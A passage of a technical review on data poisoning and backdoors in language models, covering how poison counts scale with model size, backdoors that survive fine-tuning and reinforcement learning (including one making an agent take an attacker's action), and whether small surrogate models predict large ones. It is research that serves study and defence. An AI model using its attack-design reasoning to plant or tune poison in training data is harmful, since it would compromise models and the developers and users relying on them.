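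If every update uses the whole dataset, the total push after $T$ updates is instead $\eta TNg/n$, which depends on the poison rate. This may be why doubling the clean data eliminated the backdoors in Muhamed and colleagues' full-batch runs but not always in their small-batch runs.

The calculation ignores forgetting and assumes that gradients stay the same during training. It also misses an effect that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found when continuing the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor, however many poisoned examples each update contains.

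Dilution matters more for other kinds of learning. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted up to 256 times. Models memorised a text better when the same number of copies appeared in the smaller dataset. The results may differ because a model has to retain a passage's exact wording while learning from a lot of similar text, whereas hundreds of different documents can all reinforce one backdoor. Neither study tested this explanation. Phantom Transfer also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

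### When a fixed rate hides a growing count

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poison that an attacker could post in public comments on web pages. The poison praised one company over a competitor and used no trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight. The poison rate was the same at every size, so the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest.

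They tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the increase in this preference over a clean model, in percentage points, followed by the approximate number of poison tokens.

| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 (26,000) | 9.5 (260,000) | 18.6 (2.6 million) |
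| 150 million | 4.7 (60,000) | 16.0 (600,000) | 20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | 6.5 (104,000) | 15.1 (1.0 million) | 19.6 (10 million) |
| 709 million | 11.1 (284,000) | 17.6 (2.8 million) | 20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 (520,000) | 18.7 (5.2 million) | 19.0 (52 million) |

At the highest rate, the effect hardly changes with model size, and Graf and colleagues describe it as roughly stable. At the lowest rate, it nearly quadruples as model size increases, which could suggest that larger models are easier to poison.

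Most of that trend disappears among models trained on similar numbers of poison tokens. With about 260,000 poison tokens, preference rose by 9.5 points in the smallest model. With 284,000, it rose by 11.1 points in a model 11 times as large, although the poison rate was ten times lower. At just under 3 million tokens, the increases for the same two models were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match isn't exact, as the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained less from 520,000 tokens than the 150-million-parameter model gained from 600,000. But the number of poison tokens predicts the effect much better than the poison rate does, and the largest models are not clearly more vulnerable.

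### What survives later training

These pretraining results describe models that have not yet been trained as assistants. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made Pythia-6.9B switch from English to German. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers almost eliminated it. But these examples directly opposed the backdoor, and a developer who didn't know about it might not include similar ones.

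Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through a more complete training process. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The models then went through three clean stages:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers;
- preference training, which makes better answers more likely than worse ones;
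- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks that a program can check.

The result was an agent that operates a computer through text commands. The backdoor made it take an action chosen by the attacker.

For each test prompt, Hu and colleagues generated 32 answers and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the attacker's action. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. If every answer independently has a probability $p$ of containing the action, the measure gives

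$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

An action that appears in only 2% of answers would then have a 48% success rate. The table gives both measures after the last training stage, averaged over three seeds.

| Model size | Single answers | Any of 32 answers | Range for any of 32 | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 167 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 59 |
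| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 25 |

Success rises with model size on both measures, but more steeply when answers are scored individually. On that measure, the largest model's success rate was about 70 times the smallest model's, compared with about seven times when one success in 32 answers was enough. If every answer from the middle model had the same 10.9% chance of success, its rate on the 32-answer measure would be 98%. The actual rate was 51.9%, which means that successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs.

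All three models were trained on the same poisoned and clean data, so a growing poison count can't explain the trend. But the trend could partly reflect the amount of training relative to model size, since the smallest model received nearly seven times as many tokens per weight as the largest.

In further runs, each model trained on its own dataset of roughly 25 tokens per weight. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked at any of the three model sizes. The 250-document figure from the gibberish experiments therefore doesn't apply to every behaviour, or to models that have had later training.

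With 50,000 poisoned documents and a different, generally less effective trigger, the attack success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and, in another run, 0.8% for the largest, which was trained on 100 billion tokens. These results show no steady trend with size. Each comes from a single seed, and the 20.8% looks unusually high because the same middle-sized model averaged 4.0% in the main experiment with about ten times as many poisoned documents.

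### Why size had opposite effects on survival

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after supervised fine-tuning. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift in preference (7.4 percentage points), while the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept only 4% (0.9 points) and 14% (2.6 points). The tests used three pairs of companies with 20 held-out items each, so such small differences are uncertain, but the overall decline from the smallest model to the two larger ones is clearer.

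The type of behaviour may partly explain the contrast with Hu and colleagues. A company preference can affect any relevant answer, so ordinary instruction data has more opportunity to change it than to change a backdoor, whose trigger seldom appears in clean training data. Larger models may also learn more from clean examples, which would help remove a preference that those examples affect but would have less effect on a dormant backdoor.

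Later training can even make a backdoor easier to see, so a developer who tests only the pretrained model could easily miss it. Hu and colleagues found that the average success rate of the backdoor in their 4-billion-parameter model was 30% right after pretraining, ranging from 1% to 85% across seeds, and rose to 92% after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the low initial rate to the model not yet knowing the chat format used in the test. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate little.

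The design of the poison can matter as much as model size. When Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents differently, the final success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. The backdoor's behaviour also mattered in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), where backdoors that produced gibberish survived supervised and preference training but most that unlocked harmful answers did not. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but it had inserted them by fine-tuning.

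### Damage to ordinary performance

A poison can also make a model worse at predicting clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.29 billion weights, using poisoned conversations with answers in gibberish or another language. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained without poison. The relative increase followed an approximate power law:

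$$\Delta(r)=\frac{\text{perplexity with poison}}{\text{perplexity without poison}}-1\approx C\,r^a.$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $\log C$.

A smooth model would normally have an exponent of 2. Take a model with one weight $\theta$, a clean loss of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and a poison loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Training on a mixture with poison rate $r$ minimises

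$$(1-r)\tfrac12\theta^2+r\,\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2,$$

which has its lowest point at $\theta=r$. The weight moves in proportion to the poison rate, but the clean loss rises by only $r^2/2$, because the clean loss is flat at its minimum. Doubling the poison rate therefore quadruples the damage.

The same argument works with any number of weights. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the clean training loss at its minimum $\theta_0$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the poison loss there. As in the influence-function calculation, the weights move by about $-rH^{-1}g$. If $\theta_0$ also minimises the clean test loss, the first-order change in that loss is zero, leaving

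$$\Delta(r)\approx\frac{r^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}g,$$

where $G$ is the Hessian of the test loss. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth losses with such a minimum allow only whole-number exponents, and normally give 2.

Their language models had fractional exponents that changed during training. Stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum can explain an exponent of 1. If clean training in the one-weight example stops at $\theta=0.1$, a further shift of $r$ raises the loss by $0.1r+r^2/2$, and the first term dominates when $r$ is small. To explain fractional exponents, Halder and colleagues propose that the loss has many nearly flat directions, along which training moves the weights slowly, so the poison's effect depends on how long training lasts. They prove that a related mechanism gives fractional exponents in a simplified model, but its application to language models is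 still a hypothesis.

At the end of the models' planned training, both the slope and the intercept were higher for larger models. This can make a larger model more fragile at high poison rates and less fragile at low ones. In a hypothetical case, the damage $\Delta$ at poison rate $r$ is $\Delta=r$ for a small model and $\Delta=4r^{1.5}$ for a large one. At a rate of 16%, the damage is 16% for the small model and 26% for the large one. At 1%, it is 1% and 0.4%. A comparison at one poison rate may therefore not hold at another.

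Training length may account for some of the measured trend. The models trained on 21 to 64 tokens per parameter, and the largest trained on twice as many tokens as the researchers' formula prescribes. Since the slope and intercept also change during training, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of training length.

Performance on clean inputs is also a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

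### What must stay fixed when models get larger

The experiments changed different things along with model size.

| Experiment | Same at every size | Grew with size | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Poison count, poison rate, clean data | Nothing in the data | Usually stronger |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, main runs | Poison count, tokens per weight | Clean data | About the same |
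| Hu and colleagues, main runs | Poison count, poison rate, clean data | Nothing in the data | Stronger after all stages |
| Graf and colleagues | Poison rate, tokens per weight | Poison count, clean data | Similar or stronger at first, weaker after fine-tuning |
| Halder and colleagues | Poison rates compared | Poison count, clean data | Depends on the poison rate |

To measure the effect of size itself, researchers need to give every model the same clean data, poison and later training, and test for the same behaviour with the same measure of success. The learning rate is harder to control because one rate may suit some sizes better than others. Bowen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used one rate for all sizes. Testing several rates at each size would show whether the trend depends on that choice.

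An attacker wants to know whether the same number of poisons will work on a larger model, whose developer will probably use more data and a different recipe. To test this, it makes more sense to keep the number of poisons fixed and train each model in the normal way for its size. In practice, the number of poisons may also grow if the developer collects more of the web for a larger model. Graf and colleagues estimate that each attempt to add a comment to a web page has about a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into the training data, and collecting more pages may capture more of the attacker's comments.

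## What can experiments on small networks show about large ones?

Small networks often predict quite well how large ones will respond to ordinary changes in their training data. They are less reliable when someone has optimised the data against a small network, as in many poisoning attacks. A test on a small network can still show that an attack is possible and help explain how it works, but it can't establish how often the attack would succeed on a much larger model, or that the larger model is safe.

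### The best case for small models

Developers can't afford to train a large language model on every dataset they are considering. They often train small proxy models instead and assume the large one would respond similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption on language models with 40 million to 760 million weights. They trained each size on ten datasets. Six came from sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles, and selection algorithms had chosen the other four from web text. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest one.

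The losses of a model with 57 million weights correlated strongly with those of the largest model, although the small one took 175 times less computation to train. An appendix describes the same comparison with 80 million weights and 85 times less computation, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The smallest model took 370 times less computation than the largest. Its losses still correlated well with the largest model's on four test sets, but only weakly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

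A proxy model can be informative even when it performs poorly on a task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, some small models did no better than random guessing, yet their losses tracked those of the largest model. Similarly, even if a small model never gives the attacker's intended answer, its loss may show which of two poisons comes closer to producing that answer.

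Two problems limit what these results show about poisons. First, models that agree on average can disagree on single inputs, and a targeted poison is meant to change a model's output on particular inputs. The small and large models agreed on the great majority of individual HellaSwag questions but on a smaller share of SQuAD questions. Second, ten datasets are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If ten independent points give a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98.

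### Which training examples matter

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether a small image classifier can identify the training pictures that matter to a large one. For a test picture $z$, they gave each training picture $i$ a weight $\tau_i(z)$, using TRAK on the small network. The sum of these weights over a subset $D$ of the training data predicts the loss on $z$ after training on $D$. They trained the large network on many random subsets $D_1,\dots,D_m$ and calculated

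$$\mathrm{LDS}=\text{rank correlation between}\;\; \ell\big(z;\theta(D_j)\big)\;\;\text{and}\;\sum_{i\in D_j}\tau_i(z),\qquad j=1,\dots,m.$$

Here $\theta(D_j)$ is the large network trained on subset $D_j$. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is 1 if the weights predict the order of the losses perfectly and 0 if they carry no information about it.

On ImageNet, weights computed on the large network scored 0.21, and weights computed on networks 1,000 times smaller scored 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the score dropped sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller.

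The drop on ImageNet is small, but 0.21 is a weak correlation to begin with. If two predictions have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same outcome, their correlation with each other can be as low as

$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)},$$

which is −0.92 for 0.21 and 0.19. The two scores therefore don't establish that the small and large networks depend on the same pictures. Better evidence comes from the pictures themselves, since those with the highest and lowest weights overlapped considerably across network sizes in the examples that Khaddaj and colleagues inspected.

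The networks were also all ResNets that differed only in width, and they used a scaling method that lets the same hyperparameters work at every width. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of changing depth, architecture or training recipe. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low scores to the randomness of training and the limits of current methods, and note that better methods might show a larger effect of network size.

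### Influence estimates in deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. For each test image, the researchers took the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence. They continued training without each one in turn and compared the change in the test image's loss with the estimate. The table gives the correlations for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with weight decay.

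| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Estimates were accurate in the shallow networks and mostly poor in the deep ones, especially on digits. The deeper networks had more sharply curved losses, which makes a linear estimate less accurate. In a tiny network that classified flowers from a few measurements, widening the layers from 8 units to 50 also made the estimates worse, lowering the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

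However, depth isn't the only factor. With a test image of middling loss, LeNet's correlation on digits fell from 0.83 to 0.28. Removing weight decay lowered LeNet's correlation to 0.18 but raised VGG13's on CIFAR-10 from 0.67 to 0.79. These figures are imprecise. For example, a correlation of 0.24 from 40 images is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.51.

On ImageNet, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15, but the measured effects were themselves unreliable. Two more passes through the full training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.68. Removing one of 1.2 million images could easily have a smaller effect. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue more generally that the procedures used to check influence estimates may have caused the apparent fragility.

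*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that influence estimates can be accurate for deep networks. Ilyas and Engstrom differentiate through the whole training run, as in the metagradient attack on CIFAR-10, and fix the random seed so that only the data can change the result. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with random 1% subsets removed, the predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the best older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, the correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

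The older methods' approximations were therefore a large part of the problem. But Ilyas and Engstrom predict how one training run with a known architecture, recipe and seed would have changed. They don't test whether a derivative calculated on a small network predicts the behaviour of a large one. Like the metagradient attack, their method can require a modified training recipe.

Even with an exact derivative, the predictions became less accurate as more of the data was removed, up to 20%. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the method calculates the derivative once, at the full dataset, and uses it to predict the effect of removing any subset. The derivative ignores curvature, which can matter more as the new dataset gets further from the original.

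Influence scores for language models are useful but need careful interpretation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact. The results also varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had to learn.

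### Why optimised data are different

Most of the evidence that small and large models agree comes from data that nobody designed to exploit a particular network. Even the most harmful of the ten datasets in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, which an algorithm had selected to worsen performance, consisted of ordinary text. An optimised poison is different because its maker searches for whatever affects the surrogate most, even if it doesn't affect other networks the same way.

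A simple model shows how much can be lost. Let $S$ be a poison's effect on the surrogate and $V$ its effect on the victim. Standardise both, so that across random candidate poisons each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\rho s,\qquad \mathrm{SD}[V\mid S=s]=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose the attacker finds a poison that scores 4 on the surrogate. Its expected score on the victim is 3.6 if the correlation is 0.9 and 1.2 if it is 0.3. If the attack needs a victim score above 2 to succeed, it will almost certainly work at a correlation of 0.9 and has about a 20% chance at 0.3. A random candidate would have a 2.3% chance, so even a weakly correlated surrogate makes the attacker's odds much better, though not nearly as good as the attacker would expect from the surrogate score alone.

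This calculation assumes that the relation measured on random candidates still holds at a score of 4, which is hard to check because only about one random candidate in 32,000 scores that high. A researcher who measures the correlation on 100 random candidates will probably see none above 3.

An attacker who optimises the poison can also produce examples unlike those used to measure the correlation. Suppose the surrogate's score is $S=c+u$ and the victim's is $V=c+v$, where both networks respond to $c$, only the surrogate responds to $u$, and only the victim responds to $v$. Let $c$, $u$ and $v$ vary independently in ordinary data, with variances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The correlation between $S$ and $V$ is then 0.9, and an ordinary example that scores 4 on the surrogate has an expected victim score of 3.6, as before.

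Suppose the attacker can change the three parts directly, with a limit on the total size of the change, $c^2+u^2+v^2$. Because $c$ and $u$ contribute equally to the surrogate score, the most efficient poison raises both by the same amount. A surrogate score of 4 then consists of $c=2$ and $u=2$, and the victim's score is only 2. In ordinary data, a value of 2 for $u$ would be more than six standard deviations from the average. The data used to measure the correlation would practically never contain such an example, so they would not reveal this gap between the scores.

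The same point holds more generally. Let $g_S$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the two scores, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of ordinary data. For scores that are linear in the data,

$$\rho=\frac{g_S^\top\Sigma\, g_V}{\sqrt{g_S^\top\Sigma\, g_S}\,\sqrt{g_V^\top\Sigma\, g_V}},\qquad \cos\varphi=\frac{g_S^\top g_V}{\|g_S\|\,\|g_V\|}.$$

The correlation gives more weight to directions in which ordinary data vary a lot, while gradient alignment treats all directions equally. In the example, $g_S=(1,1,0)$ and $g_V=(1,0,1)$, so the correlation is 0.9 but the alignment is only 0.5. The alignment, not the correlation, determines how much of a small optimised change carries over to the victim.

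The model also suggests why attackers benefit from using several surrogates. If each of $m$ surrogates has its own independent part $u_i$, and the attacker raises their average score to 4, the shared part becomes

$$c=\frac{4}{1+1/m}.$$

The expected victim score therefore rises from 2 with one surrogate to 3.2 with four. The benefit is smaller if the surrogates share features that the victim lacks, which may be why using four copies of ResNet-18 did little to improve Geiping and colleagues' attack on VGG11.

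Khaddaj and colleagues' results on choosing training data partly support this argument. They calculated influence scores on language models with 125 million to 760 million weights, used the scores to select documents, and trained the 760-million-weight model on each selection. Every selection clearly beat random data on SQuAD and LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. But the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's computation, whereas losses still correlated strongly at a 175-fold gap. The two experiments used different methods and tests, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

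Selection also leaves the attacker less freedom than optimisation, because the attacker can only choose from existing documents. Even so, the poison sets that Muhamed and colleagues selected on one language model seemed to lose most of their advantage on others, although the scorer carried over to larger fine-tuning runs of the same model.

Small models should be a better guide to the effects of content-based poisons, which nobody has tuned to a surrogate.

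### How much a few runs can establish

Large models are expensive to train, so researchers often test a poison on them only a few times. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves out any true success rate that would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. If none of $n$ runs succeeds, the highest rate in the interval solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.025,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.025^{1/n}.$$

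For ten runs, this is about 31%. The table gives the intervals for two results at different numbers of runs.

| Runs | No successes | 70% successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 31% | 35% to 93% |
| 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 60% to 79% |
| 1,000 | 0% to 0.4% | 67% to 73% |

An attack that succeeds in seven of ten runs could still usually fail over many more runs, or it could almost always work. If all ten runs fail, the attack's true success rate could still be nearly a third. To bring that upper limit below 1%, researchers would need about 370 runs without a success.

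Comparisons between models need many runs too. If a poison works in seven of ten runs on a small model and four of ten on a large one, chance could easily explain the difference. Researchers would need about 40 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70% and 40%.

These intervals assume independent runs, but runs that share a target picture tend to succeed or fail together. If $n$ runs consist of $k$ runs for each target, and outcomes for the same target have a correlation of $r$, they are worth about

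$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent runs. With ten targets, 30 victims per target and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs are worth only about 19. Language models have the same problem with seeds. A thousand test prompts can measure one trained model precisely, but they can't show how much the result would change if the developer trained it again.

### What a small experiment can establish

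One clear success on a small network, with a clean network for comparison, shows that an attack is possible under those conditions. It can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that poisons never work on an architecture their maker hasn't seen. It doesn't show that the attack works on a larger model, but it gives developers a reason to test whether it does.

Small networks are also useful for finding out how an attack works. Researchers can train them hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, such as the starting weights or which layers are frozen. They can then test the resulting explanation with a few runs on large models, since some parts of it may hold more widely than others.

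Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give an example from ordinary fine-tuning. They wanted four language models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, to decline more often when a question had no reliable answer. For each model, they used influence functions to rank the training examples by how much each one encouraged this behaviour. They then replaced the responses in 1,600 examples from the top or bottom of the ranking, 2.5% of the data, with ones that declined to answer. In all four models, this worked better than rewriting random examples.

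The details varied more between models. Their rankings overlapped only partly, and most strongly within a family, particularly between the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2. Both OLMo2 models improved more when Luo and colleagues rewrote the bottom of the ranking than when they rewrote the top. In the larger one, rewriting the bottom raised the share of unanswerable questions that it declined from 47% to 63%, while rewriting the top raised it to 60%. In Gemma3-4B, rewriting the top raised the share from 42% to 63% and rewriting the bottom raised it only to 49%, so a researcher who had studied only OLMo2 would have chosen the less effective examples for Gemma.

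Small models can often rank datasets correctly if the training recipe doesn't distort the comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of assembling pretraining data, using models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. They tuned the large models' hyperparameters separately for each dataset, as a developer would. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at standard learning rates, and above 0.92 when they were trained at rates below $10^{-4}$.

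They explain this with a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on test data by about

$$-\eta a+\tfrac12\eta^2 b,$$

where $a$ measures how well the training gradient matches the test gradient and $b$ measures the curvature along the step. Suppose dataset A has $a=1$ and $b=4$, while dataset B has $a=0.8$ and $b=1$. At a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.080 and B by 0.075. At 0.4, A still lowers it by 0.08 but B lowers it by 0.24, so the ranking reverses. With a very small learning rate, the first term decides the ranking, and that term appears to order datasets similarly in small and large models.

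A very small learning rate may be less useful for ranking poisons. Whether a model learns a backdoor can depend strongly on the learning rate, and a model trained at a very small one may not learn any backdoors. Researchers might still be able to rank them by the model's loss on the attacker's intended output, but Wang and colleagues tested only ordinary datasets. Their results also don't cover poisons optimised against the small model.

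A correct ranking from a small model doesn't give the success rates on a larger one. If the rate on a large model were always the square of the rate on a small one, the ranking would stay the same, but a 90% rate would fall to 81% and a 30% rate to 9%. The surrogate can also underestimate the success rate, as it did for MetaPoison.

An attack's failure on a small model is weak evidence that a larger one is safe. The larger model may be able to learn something that the small one can't, and the effect of model size can differ between attacks and even reverse at another poison rate. A failed test also covers only the version of the attack the researchers tried. Gradient matching, for example, became far more effective against random crops and flips once Geiping and colleagues accounted for them.

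### A test that would support extrapolation

To predict what happens in larger models, researchers would need to vary the sizes of the surrogate and the victim separately. For example, they could make poisons on language models with 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion weights, then train victims with 100 million to 10 billion weights on each one. They should include random poisons, poisons selected from ordinary examples, and fully optimised poisons. For each pair of models, they could calculate the share of the poison's advantage that survives:

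$$R=\frac{V_{\text{chosen}}-V_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{chosen}}-S_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $V$ and $S$ are the average effects on the victim and the surrogate, each divided by the standard deviation of random poisons' effects on that model. In the examples above, $R$ was 0.9 or 0.3 for a poison selected from random candidates, and 0.5 for the optimised one. If $R$ is much lower for optimised poisons than for selected ones, the correlation on ordinary data is a poor guide to how well the attack transfers.

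Researchers should train each victim model the way models of its size are normally trained, and record the loss on the attacker's intended output as well as the success rate. They also need several seeds and many targets for each size. Planting several unrelated backdoors in one training run would give more observations for the same compute, if separate tests showed that the backdoors didn't interfere with each other.

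Most importantly, the researchers would fit a trend to the smaller models and publish a predicted range for the largest before training it. They should do this for at least two model families, because a trend in one may not hold in another. Wang and colleagues completed more than 20,000 training runs on models with up to 1 billion weights, so a large study at the smaller sizes is realistic. The largest sizes might get only a few runs each, so the published range would have to be wide enough to include the uncertainty from small samples. If the prediction failed for a model ten times larger than those used to make it, there would be little reason to trust the same trend for one a hundred times larger.
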